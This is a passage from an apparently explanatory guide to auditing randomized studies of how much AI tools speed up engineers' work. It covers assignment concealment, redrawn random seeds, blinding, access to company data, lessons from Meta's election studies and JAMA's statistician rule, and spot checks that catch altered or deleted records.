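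### Guessing the next assignment

Engineers may be able to work out the next assignment without seeing the list. Researchers often assign in *blocks*, small groups with equal numbers in each arm, so that the arms stay about the same size throughout. A block of four has two AI tasks (A) and two no-AI tasks (N), in one of six orders:

AANN, NNAA, ANAN, ANNA, NANA, NAAN

Someone who knows that the block size is four and has seen the earlier assignments can always predict the fourth. In the orders AANN and NNAA, she can also predict the third. On average she can be certain of (2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6 = 1.33 assignments out of four, or one third. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* (Berger et al., 2021) gives the same figure and calculates that she will be right 71% of the time overall if she also guesses sensibly at the rest.

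Suppose that AI makes no difference in the invented study, and that engineers change which task they submit only when they are certain of the next arm. They submit a task a fifth shorter than usual if it is the AI arm and a quarter longer if it is the no-AI arm. Each choice shifts the task's log hours by 0.22 and affects a third of the tasks in its arm. The arms' mean log hours therefore differ by 2 × 0.22/3 ≈ 0.15, which makes AI appear to reduce task time by 14%.

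Some medical researchers have probably exploited predictable blocks. The CONSORT commentary cites a study of 179 unblinded trials, in which small blocks were associated with subversion of the assignments. Berger and colleagues describe an arthritis drug trial with 51 young patients that used blocks of two, in separate lists for patients with few and with many affected joints. The lists were mirror images, so learning one assignment could reveal the next three. US regulators found that four patients had received assignments from the wrong list, which could have reversed the treatment for three of them. Nobody established whether anyone did this on purpose. An uplift study with separate lists for bugs and new features would be vulnerable to the same manipulation, because an engineer could relabel a bug as a feature.

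Varying the block size does not help much, according to Berger and colleagues. Staff who know the block size can predict assignments, so *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers trial protocols, recommends describing the blocks in a separate document. In an uplift study, only the auditor should have that document.

The specimen plan has a milder version of this problem because it promises each engineer exactly ten tasks in each arm. On average, an engineer who keeps count will know the last 1.8 of her 20 assignments in advance and can guess 62% of all 20 correctly.

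A separate coin toss for each task removes the pattern completely. Berger and colleagues simulated 50-person trials of a useless treatment in which staff guessed the next patient's assignment and picked a healthier or sicker patient to suit it. Assigning patients in blocks of two raised the false positive rate from 5% to nearly 40%, while with coin tosses it stayed at 5%.

With coin tosses, some engineers will get, say, 12 tasks in one arm and eight in the other. This imbalance would reduce the invented study's precision about as much as cutting it from 800 tasks to 760, but the study could still detect a saving of about 18%. When tasks arrive one by one, the developer should accept the imbalance and promise only an average of ten tasks per engineer in each arm.

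### Drawing again until the arms look right

A developer that controls the random seed can bias the study without predicting any assignments. It can draw 100 complete sets of assignments and keep the one that puts the easiest tasks in the AI arm. Because each set is randomly generated, the final list would not show that the developer had discarded the other 99.

The engineers' forecasts tell the developer which set to keep. If forecasts are measured in standard deviations, the difference between the arms' average forecasts has a standard error of 0.071 across draws. The most favourable of 100 draws is typically 2.5 standard errors from zero. Forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with log hours, which have a standard deviation of 1.0, so the difference in log hours shifts by

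0.6 × 2.5 × 0.071 ≈ 0.11

and a useless tool appears to cut the time by about 10%. It would also show a statistically significant saving about 30% of the time, instead of 2.5%. Even ten draws would produce a spurious saving of 6%, and 1,000 would produce 13%. A developer that wanted a low figure would keep the least favourable of the 100 draws, which would make a real saving of 20% look like 11%.

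Adjusting for the forecast removes this bias if the developer used only the forecast to choose the draw. The regression then compares tasks with similar forecasts, so having more easy tasks in one arm no longer biases the estimate. The engineers must have recorded their forecasts before the draw, and the regression must correctly describe the relation between forecasts and hours. Berger and colleagues advise researchers to adjust for the variables named in their plan whether or not the arms differ on them.

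The adjustment removes only part of the spurious saving when the developer knows more than the registered forecasts show. Suppose a manager's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with log hours, and the registered forecasts are a cruder version of those predictions. If he uses his own predictions to pick the best of 100 draws, the spurious saving is 13% before the adjustment and still 6% after it.

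Making redrawing impossible, as the beacon does, is safer. But a developer could still cancel the study after a few unfavourable assignments and start again with a list it describes as corrected. The plan should therefore allow only one draw. If the study is restarted, the auditor should publish the reason and the abandoned assignments.

### Keeping engineers in their arms

Even after a fair draw, somebody has to make sure that engineers work as assigned. If each engineer stayed in one arm, the company could switch off AI on half the accounts. But in the invented study, engineers move between arms, sometimes several times a day. Each task therefore needs its own workspace, meaning a separate copy of the code with its own permissions. The company's AI systems should accept a request from an engineer in the study only if it comes from a workspace in the AI arm.

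Engineers at an AI company have many other ways to reach a model, and the developer cannot block all of them.

| Way around the assignment | Control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's account, or one set up for an automated process | Tie every AI request to a named person and a workspace | A colleague who asks the question on the engineer's behalf |
| A public chatbot on a work computer | Block AI sites while a no-AI task is open | New or obscure sites |
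| A personal phone or laptop | Forbid it, and record the screens of a sample of sessions | Most use of a second device |
| AI features in search engines and editors | Switch them off, and let the auditor test the setup before the first task | Features that a software update switches on again |
| Code or notes that AI produced for an earlier task | Label AI output, and log any reuse in the no-AI arm | Ideas that the engineer remembers |

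Kelly and colleagues also recommend monitoring compliance. In METR's first experiment, three of 54 screen recordings showed an engineer using AI when the rules forbade it. If engineers in the invented study broke the rule equally often, and AI helped them as much as in the AI arm, the measured saving would fall only from 20% to roughly 19%. If they used AI on a quarter of no-AI tasks, it would fall to roughly 15%. The second case seems more realistic for people who now use AI all day.

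Controls on accounts don't prevent spillover, such as someone using an AI-written tool on a no-AI task. Kelly and colleagues recommend choosing the unit of randomization to match how people affect one another. The auditor can assign closely related tickets together, so that all the work on one feature falls in the same arm. If the 800 tasks formed 400 related pairs, and the times within a pair had a correlation of 0.3, the smallest detectable saving would rise only from 18% to 20%. This loses much less precision than randomizing whole teams, but it doesn't prevent spillover from tools that spread across the company.

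The AI arm needs enforcement as well, because the model may change. Paskov and colleagues sorted the nine challenges their experts described by how far each one stems from the nature of language models. They put only one in the top category, which was keeping the treatment the same throughout a study. The experts' remedies include fixed snapshots of a model. An AI company can provide these more easily than an outside researcher, because it holds the model's files and decides when to retire them.

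The auditor can ask for a hash of the model's files at the start and compare it with a hash of the files in use later. The hash would not reveal a change in the instructions, the safety filters or the computing power per request, so the auditor should also send the model a fixed set of test questions every day. Answers vary a little even when nothing has changed, so a lasting shift in the scores matters more than a single odd answer.

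The developer should record anything that goes wrong in a deviation log. Each entry gives the task, the date, what happened, who reported it, and whether that person knew which arm the task was in or how many hours were spent on it. Engineers should be able to add entries without going through their managers, and the auditor should hold a copy that nobody can edit.

The auditor should publish the number of deviations in each arm and be suspicious of a very short log. At the rate in METR's recordings, engineers would break the rule on about 22 of the 400 no-AI tasks, so if the log lists none, probably nobody checked for them.

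### What blinding can and cannot repair

Concealment ends when the engineer learns which arm she is in. After that, only *blinding*, which means withholding the assignment from people it might influence, could keep that knowledge from affecting the result. The CONSORT commentary notes that researchers can always conceal the next assignment but cannot always blind a trial. An engineer knows whether she has AI, and she may also know that management hopes for a high figure before a product launch or a low one before a safety review.

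The people who judge a participant's work need not know which arm it came from. Page and colleagues report that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated effects on subjective yes-or-no outcomes by 36%, although this comes from one study and its interval runs from 4% to 57%. When they combined studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, they found almost no exaggeration. Time is an objective outcome in an uplift study, but someone has to decide when a task is finished. A reviewer who favours AI might approve a sloppy solution from the AI arm and send back an equally sloppy one from the no-AI arm, which would add hours to the second task. Blinded review prevents this bias and also keeps it out of any score for code quality.

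To blind the reviewers, the auditor can choose them from another team and remove names, chat records and any labels that AI tools attach to code. An automatic formatter can hide some differences in style. Reviewers may still recognize AI's work, so the auditor should ask them to guess which arm each task was in. If they guess at random on all 800 tasks, they will nearly always be right on between 46% and 54% of them. A higher score suggests that the blinding has failed but does not prove it, because reviewers might be guessing from quality. For example, if AI leads engineers to write more thorough tests, a reviewer could guess correctly from the tests without favouring either arm.

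Blinded review cannot correct for how hard the engineers tried. If engineers who want the model to look good take 10% longer on every no-AI task, a useless tool will appear to save 9% of their time. The reviewer will find nothing wrong, because the recorded hours are accurate and the finished code is fine. An engineer who resents losing her usual tools may also work more slowly for a day without intending to deceive anyone.

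The developer can at least weaken the incentive. Managers shouldn't see individual engineers' results, tie bonuses to them, or say which result they want. Before the first task, the auditor can ask engineers in confidence how much they expect AI to help and which result they think management wants. If the saving comes mostly from engineers who think management wants a large one, the auditor should report this. This pattern would not prove bias, since engineers who are enthusiastic about AI may also be better at using it.

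A comparison between a stronger and a weaker model allows proper blinding, because the company can run both behind the same interface and hide their names. Engineers may still recognize a model by its speed or its mistakes, so the auditor should ask them to guess which model they used. Blinding would protect the estimate of how much more the new model helps than the old one, but not the comparison with no AI.

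## Running the auditor's analysis on the company's raw data

When engineers finish the last task in the hypothetical study, the auditor has the assignment list and a copy of the registered analysis script. The hours, approval times and AI usage logs are on the company's systems, next to research material that the company will not let anyone copy, so the auditor has to run its code there.

### Preparing the code without the data

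The auditor first needs a *data dictionary*, a list of every field in the analysis with its source and exact meaning. The invented study needs only a short one.

| Field | Source | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Task number | Assignment service | The number the task received on entry |
| Engineer | Assignment service | A code that replaces the name |
| Arm | Auditor's assignment list | AI or no AI |
| Forecast | Entry form | Hours the engineer expected to need without AI |
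| Working hours | Time log | Hours spent on the task, with shared time divided equally |
| Status | Work tracker | Approved, unfinished at data lock, abandoned or duplicate, with the date |
| AI requests | AI usage log | Number of requests from the task's workspace |

None of these seven fields reveals what a task was about, so the developer can let the auditor read them row by row and still keep the task descriptions, code and chat records private. If a developer refuses all access to rows because they are secret, the auditor should ask which of the fields need to be kept secret.

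The developer then supplies *synthetic records*, made-up rows exported by the same program that will export the real ones. The auditor adds a known effect to them, along with some typical faults, such as a ticket reopened after approval or a time log that switches from hours to minutes. This tests whether the script can process the company's files correctly, whereas the earlier test on simulated data checked whether the statistics worked.

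The auditor runs the script on the synthetic records in its own office, then again inside the company. If the outputs differ, perhaps because of an old software version or an altered script, the auditor can find the cause before any real results depend on the script.

### Locking and extracting the records

In the specimen plan, data lock comes four weeks after the last assignment. Engineers use the company's work tracker every day, so the company cannot freeze it. Instead, the company makes a read-only copy of the study's records, and the auditor immediately hashes the copy. Anyone who later finds an error must leave the locked value in place and log a correction. The auditor then runs the analysis with and without the corrections.

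A hash taken at data lock can't show whether records were changed in the three months before it. The developer could also send the auditor a hash of each day's new records every night, which would later prove whether any of them had changed by data lock. Some will have changed for innocent reasons, such as timesheet corrections, but the developer would have to explain each change.

Someone from the auditor should read the database query before the company's staff run it, and watch them extract the data. A single condition in the query, such as "status is approved", would silently drop every unfinished task. The auditor then compares the extracted rows with its assignment list. It gave out 800 assignments, so it should get 800 rows back, including the abandoned tasks and the duplicates. If it gets 797, the company has to find the other three or explain in writing why it can't.

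The auditor should take each task's arm from its own assignment list and ignore any copy the company has kept. Suppose AI makes no difference, but in the company's copy someone swaps the labels of the ten slowest tasks in the AI arm with those of the ten fastest in the no-AI arm. AI would then appear to cut task time by 21%, even though every recorded hour is genuine and no row is missing.

### Running the code and releasing the results

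The company's security staff can read the script in advance to make sure it copies nothing it shouldn't. The auditor then runs the script on a machine without a network connection. The script computes the hash of the data file and prints it above the results, which ties the output to the locked records. A company that controlled the machine could fake this output, so the auditor should supply the machine or repeat the run on one it chooses.

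The company will want to check the results for secrets before they leave its premises, which gives it a chance to find a reason to withhold an unwelcome figure. The auditor can reduce this risk by having the company approve the form of the output in advance, using the tables from the synthetic run. The company's reviewer then only has to confirm that the real output contains the same tables and nothing else, and that no table describes a group of only two or three engineers. If the reviewer still objects, the contract's redaction terms apply. The auditor should take a hash of the full output before the review so it can later prove what the company removed.

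The report should list every departure from the plan. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, is a good model. It examines what happened when people left the two platforms before the 2020 US election, and its appendix lists six deviations and clarifications. The list is routine, as most honest lists will be. For example, the researchers had planned to measure people's earlier use of the platform over 90 days, but technical limitations reduced this to 30. They also replaced one statistical correction with a newer version and split the planned paper in two.

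### What each kind of access proves

Some companies will refuse to show the auditor any of the raw data and will instead offer to run the auditor's code on it or have their own staff do the analysis.

| Arrangement | What readers can conclude | What may still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor sees the raw rows | The estimate follows from the company's records, and the records look plausible | Convincing changes that someone made to the records before extraction |
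| The auditor's code runs on rows that no outsider sees | The estimate follows from one identified file by a known method | Also any fault that the code does not test for |
| Company staff run analyses that outsiders specify | The company says that this code gave this result | Also missing rows, repeated runs and misreported output |

Reading the rows helps because nobody can write a test for every possible fault. Suppose 20 of the 400 tasks in the AI arm were logged in minutes instead of hours. Each would look 60 times as long as it was, which adds ln 60 ≈ 4.09 to its log hours. The average for the arm would rise by 20 × 4.09/400 ≈ 0.20, and nearly all of the usual 20% saving would disappear. A person scrolling through the rows would notice a bug fix that supposedly took 300 hours, even if nobody had thought to write a check for that error.

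If auditors run their own code on rows they can't see, they at least know that it ran once, on the locked file. If company staff run the code, they could try several versions of the data and send back the result they like best. Printing the hash and the row counts doesn't prevent this, because staff could edit the output.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This would suit an uplift study well, since one person can read 800 short rows in a day. They also mention using AI to summarize or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. An AI system could read the hidden task descriptions and report whether the two arms contain similar work. But the auditor would have to trust the system's output without seeing what it had read, and AI agents made many mistakes in the Hugging Face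 investigation.

### A trial that shows outsiders only aggregates

*AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026; American Economic Association registry, trial 18655) describes a study in which a large technology firm's own team runs analysis code that Stanford researchers direct, and the researchers see only the aggregate results. Thousands of the firm's sales and support staff took part. The firm randomly gave some of them a set of AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and suggest what to say, while the others worked without the tools for several quarters in 2024 and 2025.

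This is still better than a company report, because outsiders choose the method and the firm's analysts would have to deceive their academic partners to change the answer. But if the firm left out one sales office, the researchers might never find out. The firm had even determined the number of people in each arm internally, and would disclose it only after the researchers signed a nondisclosure agreement. An uplift auditor needs that number at the start to tell whether people or tasks have gone missing.

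Bloom and Moore also registered the trial in May 2026, after the experimental period. According to the entry, they are replicating the firm's earlier analysis for two of the primary outcomes, both measures of sales performance. The firm therefore already had its own results for those two outcomes when Bloom and Moore registered the trial. The registration can still constrain the new analyses, such as whether workers learn from the tools and whether less productive workers leave.

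### Meta's election studies

The outside academics who studied the 2020 election with Meta had more control. Meta, then called Facebook, promised to register the plans under embargo and not to pay the academics (Facebook, 2020), though it covered the research costs. According to Allcott and colleagues, the lead academics had the final say over each plan and paper, and Meta could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information. Meta requested no changes to the paper on leaving Facebook and Instagram.

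The academics had much less control over the data. Meta's researchers wrote the code that turned platform records into tables, and the academics reviewed and approved it. They looked at anonymized samples or totals while a Meta employee shared a screen. Where possible, they also repeated the analyses on Meta's secure research platform, using data without personal identifiers.

An uplift study could have an outside organization link its data. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, used NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, to match participants to voting records by name and address. NORC found a reliable match for about 48% of participants and identified them to the researchers only by anonymous codes. A similar organization could link engineers' task records to their personnel files without showing the auditor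 or the engineers' managers the combined data with names attached.

Meta claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" (Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) is the source of the phrase). Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, disagreed. He had observed the project for three years, with no pay from Meta and no part in writing the papers, and had sat through about 350 online meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he stood by his conclusion that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but not a model for future collaborations, because it was "independence by permission". His published commentary went further and called this "not independent at all", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election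 project a model for research on big tech?*

One of Wagner's reasons was that the academics never had the raw data. They could have had it by becoming temporary Meta employees, but they declined in order to stay independent. Another was that they could request only data they knew about. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything more. Meta had refused one team's request for data on the connections between users. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and mentioned another kind that a different paper was using. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other. An uplift auditor should ask for an inventory of every system that records engineers' work, so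 that it knows what data it can request.

The arguments continued in 2025, when critics wrote that the academics had let industry partners control how variables were coded. Two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer, strongly disagreed in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025). The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings harder to replicate, and that failing to disclose it hinders peer review. The advertising study used a Meta classifier to identify posts about politics and social issues, but it disclosed this and published error rates. Of the English-language Facebook posts the classifier flagged, 83% were flagged correctly, and it caught 82% of the posts it should have flagged. Disclosure addresses the complaint about peer review, but outsiders still cannot rebuild the classifier.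 If a developer uses its own software to sort tickets or label code as AI-written, the auditor should check a sample of the labels by hand.

### When the company changes the product during the study

A more serious dispute concerned what the control group had seen. In a preregistered experiment that ran from late September to late December 2020, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed. But Meta made 63 emergency changes to that feed around the election, partly to reduce misinformation, and the published study did not report them.

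In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used other data from Meta to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the temporary changes might account for a considerable part of the reported difference. They cautioned that the two studies define untrustworthy content differently, that the periods do not quite match, and that a surge in election misinformation may have affected the estimate.

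To estimate roughly how much the changes could have affected the result, suppose that they caused the whole 24% drop, applied throughout the experiment and had no effect on the time-ordered feed. Without them, the usual feed would have had 0.591/0.76 ≈ 0.78 times as much untrustworthy content as the time-ordered feed, a difference of 22% instead of 41%. Even on these generous assumptions, the algorithm would still have reduced such content, but only about half as much.

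*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the researchers stand by their process and results and say they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper acknowledged that another ranking system might have given different results. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they do not know what most of Meta's changes did or when Meta made them. A leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped write, describes only 12 of the 63 changes. Meta withdrew some of these by early December and reinstated them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

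Registering the plan and checking the code could not have prevented this dispute, because readers lacked a record of the changes the company made to its own product. An uplift auditor should therefore extract both the hours and the change log for every model and coding tool in the study. The log should cover both arms, because a company could also speed up the no-AI arm, for example by improving the search engine halfway through.

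### What JAMA's rule changed

Meta's academics had to accept the company's terms because nobody else could supply the data. Leading medical journals have more leverage, since drug companies want to publish their results in them. In 2005, JAMA began to require an independent analysis by an academic statistician for every industry-sponsored trial. The rule gave the journal someone outside the company to hold to account. JAMA's editor, Catherine DeAngelis, explained in American Medical News (2010) that if anyone questioned the analysis, the journal could call the dean of the statistician's institution.

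*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) compared the three years before the rule with the three years after. The number of trials with industry funding or support fell from 107 to 63 in JAMA. It rose from 155 to 196 in the New England Journal of Medicine and from 106 to 129 in The Lancet, neither of which had such a rule.

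Wager and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for the fall is that companies took their trials elsewhere, but something else may have contributed, because the number of trials fell most where academics usually did the analysis anyway. Trials with mixed funding fell from 23 to 5, and those for which a company had only supplied materials fell from 35 to 19, while trials funded by industry alone fell from 49 to 39. JAMA's total submissions also fell, from 5,744 in 2005 to 5,354 in 2006, but Wager and colleagues could not tell how many industry trials companies submitted or the journal accepted. They also did not assess whether the published analyses got better, so their study cannot show whether the rule protected readers.

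JAMA dropped the rule in 2013. American Medical News (2013) reported that no other major medical journal had adopted it, and the new editor, Howard Bauchner, cited advances in reporting standards. Policy & Medicine's *JAMA Drops Requirement for Independent Statistical Analysis for Industry Funded Trials* (2013) quotes him as keeping the right to request a trial's entire data set if reviewers raised concerns. Companies still do much of the analysis. In a sample of 200 industry-funded trials described by the drug bulletin Prescrire, the company took part in analysing the data in 73% and the academic authors in only 40%.

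Critics doubted that the rule addressed the right problem. *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies*, a response in the BMJ, asked which past cases of misconduct a review by an academic statistician would have prevented. A statistician who receives the full data set can find a wrong calculation or an exclusion that favors the sponsor, but may have no way to tell that a patient's record is false.

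An AI developer can publish an uplift figure on its own website, so journals can't impose a similar rule. An auditor can refuse to sign without access to the raw data, but if JAMA's experience is a guide, some developers will then look for a less strict auditor. The requirement would work better as part of a standard that all auditors adopt, or of the safety rules that rely on the figure.

### Tasks that engineers did in the wrong arm

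The auditor has to deal with tasks that did not go as planned. The specimen plan's intention-to-treat rule counts a task assigned to be done without AI as a no-AI task even when the usage log shows that the engineer used AI, which can seem perverse.

Suppose that AI makes no difference to how long tasks take in the invented study, but engineers in the no-AI arm use it anyway on the longest 10% of their tasks. If an analyst moves those 40 tasks to the AI arm, AI will appear to make tasks take 43% longer. If he drops them, it will appear to make tasks take 22% longer. He will correctly find no difference only if he leaves them in the arm the auditor's draw assigned them to. Engineers chose to use AI on those tasks because they were hard, so moving or dropping them leaves the AI arm with harder tasks, on average, than the no-AI arm.

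When AI does save time, intention-to-treat analysis understates the effect of using it. The auditor can estimate the effect of use by dividing by the difference in usage. If engineers used AI on every task in the AI arm and a quarter of those in the no-AI arm, a measured difference of −0.165 would become

−0.165 / (1 − 0.25) = −0.22

This adjustment assumes that the assignment affects the time only through the use of AI. That assumption would fail if engineers worked more slowly because they were annoyed at losing their tools. The adjustment also needs a complete usage log, but the log will miss a chatbot on somebody's phone. The developer should report the adjusted figure second and define "use" in the plan. Allcott and colleagues made a similar adjustment, but their plan had not specified exactly how to measure whether people stayed off the platforms, so they had to decide later.

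### Tasks that engineers abandoned

Intention-to-treat analysis cannot show how long an unfinished task would have taken. The specimen plan treats the hours logged so far as a minimum. The usual statistical method then assumes that an engineer who gave up after nine hours had about as much work left as engineers who were still working at that point. But people often give up because they can see that a task will take far longer.

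The auditor can avoid this assumption by calculating *bounds*, the largest and smallest effects consistent with the finished tasks. Suppose engineers finish every task in the AI arm but abandon 10% of those in the no-AI arm, and the difference in log hours between the finished tasks is −0.20. This comparison is unfair because about 10% of the tasks in the AI arm are ones engineers would have abandoned without AI, and nobody knows which.

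So the auditor tries both extremes. It removes the longest 10% of the tasks in the AI arm, relative to each engineer's typical time, and recalculates the difference. Then it puts them back and removes the shortest 10% instead. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.0, removing either end shifts the average of the rest by 0.195:

−0.20 − 0.195 = −0.395, a time reduction of about 33%

−0.20 + 0.195 = −0.005, a time reduction of under 1%

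These are called Lee bounds, after the economist David Lee. They require random assignment and a complete list of the assigned tasks. They also assume that AI never makes an engineer abandon a task she would have finished without it. They cover only tasks that engineers would finish with or without AI, so they leave out any benefit from finishing work that engineers would otherwise have abandoned. Only this example needs the bell curve, because with real data the auditor can sort and trim the tasks directly.

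It is hard to tell where in this range the true saving lies. If engineers abandon tasks that are long even with AI, the saving is close to 33%. If they abandon tasks that are long only without AI, the saving on the remaining tasks could be much closer to zero.

Chance error widens the range by about 0.15 at each end, so it runs from a saving of 42% to a loss of 16%. If the auditor applied the specimen plan's decision rule to this wider range, the developer could claim neither that AI saves time nor that the saving is less than a third.

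The auditor can narrow the bounds by grouping tasks with similar forecasts and removing tasks within each group. If engineers abandoned 10% of the no-AI tasks in every group, and forecasts had the usual correlation of 0.6 with actual times, the bounds would be about 4% and 30%. The bounds also narrow when engineers finish more tasks. If they abandoned 5% of the no-AI tasks and the auditor didn't use forecasts, the bounds would be 9% and 27%.

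Allcott and colleagues used similar forecasts to tighten their bounds within ten groups of people with similar predicted outcomes. Encouraging people to leave Facebook improved their emotional state by 0.048 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.074). The bounds were 0.003 and 0.094, so missing responses could account for nearly all of the measured effect, or could have hidden an effect almost twice as large. For Instagram, the estimate was 0.036 and the confidence interval also excluded zero, but the bounds of −0.011 and 0.092 included it.

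If engineers abandon 10% of the tasks in both arms, the two bounds are the same, but they could still be wrong because they assume that AI never causes anyone to give up. That assumption would be false if engineers abandoned long, tedious tasks when working without AI, and abandoned tasks on which AI had misled them when working with it. The auditor should therefore read the reasons engineers gave for abandoning tasks in each arm.

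### Altered records

None of these methods can correct for false hours. Suppose AI saves 20% of the time, and someone at the company cuts the recorded hours for every task in the AI arm by 10% before the first hash. The auditor still receives all 800 rows, the hashes match, and the code runs without errors, but it reports a saving of 28%.

Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that the party under audit can manipulate the evidence, and that auditors should therefore test the evidence itself. Running correct code on altered records only reproduces the altered answer. To detect the change, the auditor has to compare the recorded hours with other evidence of the same work that whoever altered the hours could not also alter.

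## Spot-checking records against independent traces

A *spot check* compares a sample of study records with independent traces of the work, such as saved code. Suppose a record in the invented study lists a task as finished in three hours on a Tuesday. If the engineer's workspace shows that she was still saving code for the task on Wednesday afternoon, the record is probably wrong.

The auditor needs to check in both directions between study records and evidence of the work. In a backward check, which accountants call vouching, the auditor starts from a study record and looks for evidence that the work happened as recorded. This can expose a task that nobody did or hours that somebody changed, but not a missing record, because the auditor only looks at records that exist. In a forward check, which accountants call tracing, the auditor starts from evidence of work, such as a finished code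 change, and looks for the matching study record. Auditors find deleted records this way, and sometimes tasks that engineers kept out of the study.

### Traces inside an AI company

Engineers leave traces of their work in systems the company built for other purposes, and some are easier to alter than others.

| Trace | Who could alter it | How well it measures time |
|---|---|---|
| Version-control history, the dated log of changes to the code | The engineer can set the dates on her own changes; administrators can rewrite the history, but colleagues' copies would then differ | Fairly well while she writes code, badly while she reads or thinks |
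| Code review | Administrators, though the reviewer may remember the discussion | Dates the end of a task precisely; says little about hours worked |
| Model-usage logs | Staff who run the company's AI systems | Well in the AI arm; in the no-AI arm they only reveal rule-breaking |
| Compute jobs | The infrastructure team, but an outside cloud provider may have its own billing records | Exact for the machine, but the engineer may be doing something else |
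| Calendars | The engineer and her assistants or managers | Show some hours when she was not on the task |
| Interviews | The engineer, perhaps under pressure from a manager | Badly for hours, well for explaining an odd record |
| The auditor's assignment service | Nobody at the company | Gives the start, and so the longest time the task can have taken |

An administrator with wide access could alter several of these logs at once. The developer should therefore include them in the nightly hashes it sends the auditor. Companies also delete many logs after a few weeks, so the agreement has to require the developer to keep them until the audit is over.

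The AI arm leaves far more traces than the no-AI arm. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems produce extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that continuously monitoring people is neither practical nor socially acceptable. An engineer who spends a morning working out a bug on paper leaves no trace. This imbalance is a problem because a developer can inflate the saving by altering the times in either arm. Adding 22% to every time in the no-AI arm has the same effect as cutting every time in the AI arm by 18%.

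Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups develop time-tracking software to show how researchers divide their hours. For an uplift study, the auditor could supply the software and have it send each day's totals to the auditor and the company at the same time. Nobody could then change the totals later without being noticed, though engineers could still forget to start the software.

### How many records to check

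Suppose that 40 of the 800 records are false, and that the auditor always recognizes a false record when it checks one. The first record it draws at random is genuine with probability 760/800. If so, the next is genuine with probability 759/799, and so on. The chance that all 57 records in a sample are genuine is

(760/800) × (759/799) × … × (704/744) ≈ 0.048

so a sample of 57 finds at least one false record with a probability of 95%. The size of the study makes little difference. With 8,000 records, 5% of them false, the auditor would need to check 59.

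If the auditor checks 57 records and finds nothing wrong, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 40 of the 800 are recognizably false, meaning that they differ enough from their traces for the auditor to notice. If 40 records were false but only 20 were recognizably so, a sample of 57 would have a 78% chance of including at least one of those 20, and the auditor would need to check about 110 records to raise that chance to 95%.

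### Deleted records

Suppose that AI makes no difference, and that somebody deletes the 40 records in the AI arm that are slowest relative to each engineer's usual time. If log hours follow a bell curve, the average for the remaining 360 records falls by 0.195, so AI appears to cut task time by about 18%. The auditor could check all the remaining records against the code history and find nothing wrong, because each one is accurate.

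An outsider also could not learn much from the number of records in each arm alone. If the auditor had assigned each task by a separate fair coin toss, a gap at least as large as 400 to 360 would occur about 15% of the time (40/√760 ≈ 1.45 standard errors from an even split).

If the plan had specified exactly 400 tasks per arm, the gap would stand out, but whoever deleted the records could hide it by also deleting the 40 fastest records in the no-AI arm. Each arm would then have 360 records, and the apparent saving would rise to 32%.

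The auditor can spot either deletion immediately, because 40 or 80 entries on the assignment list have no matching record. The auditor can then look for the missing tasks in the code history and usage logs, which probably still show the work. If the developer cannot restore the records, the auditor at least knows how many are missing, from which arm, and roughly how long the tasks took.

An auditor without a list would have to start from the engineers' finished code changes. If 40 of 800 changes had no study record, a random sample of 57 would again include at least one of them with 95% probability. But engineers also do work outside the study, so the auditor would have to decide whether each unmatched change belonged in it, and the developer could easily dispute those decisions.

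### Altered hours

Someone who changes hours instead of deleting records leaves the count intact. To lower the AI arm's average log hours by 0.20 by altering 40 of its 400 records, they would have to lower each one's log hours by 2.0, which means dividing the recorded time by e² ≈ 7.4. With only 20 records, they would have to divide each time by about 55, and a task that took two working days would be recorded as taking 17 minutes. A large false effect therefore requires either altering many records or entering absurd times, and checking a sample of a few dozen records has a good chance of catching it.

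The altered records may still look ordinary in the spreadsheet. The 40 slowest tasks in the AI arm typically take about 5.8 times as long as the engineer's usual task, but dividing their times by 7.4 makes them look slightly faster than usual. The code history reveals the alteration because it shows a week of work on a task recorded as taking a few hours.

Cutting every recorded time in the AI arm by 18% also lowers the average by 0.20, and it is much harder to detect. A nine-hour task would be recorded as 7.4 hours. A random sample of 57 records would contain about 28 of these false ones, and the auditor might pass them all, because an auditor can't reliably tell nine hours from 7.4 using code history or an engineer's memory.

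To catch this, the auditor needs an independent clock, meaning a second estimate of working time that the company did not derive from the recorded hours. The clock can be crude if the auditor compares many records. Suppose it counts the quarter-hours in which the engineer's workspace shows any activity, and that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, so it is often wrong by a factor of 1.6 either way. The auditor takes the gap between recorded time and clock time for each task and compares the average gap in the two arms. With 98 tasks from each arm, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is

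2.8 × √(0.5²/98 + 0.5²/98) ≈ 0.20

which is just enough. If a program makes the comparison for all 800 tasks, the auditor can detect a cut of about 9%.

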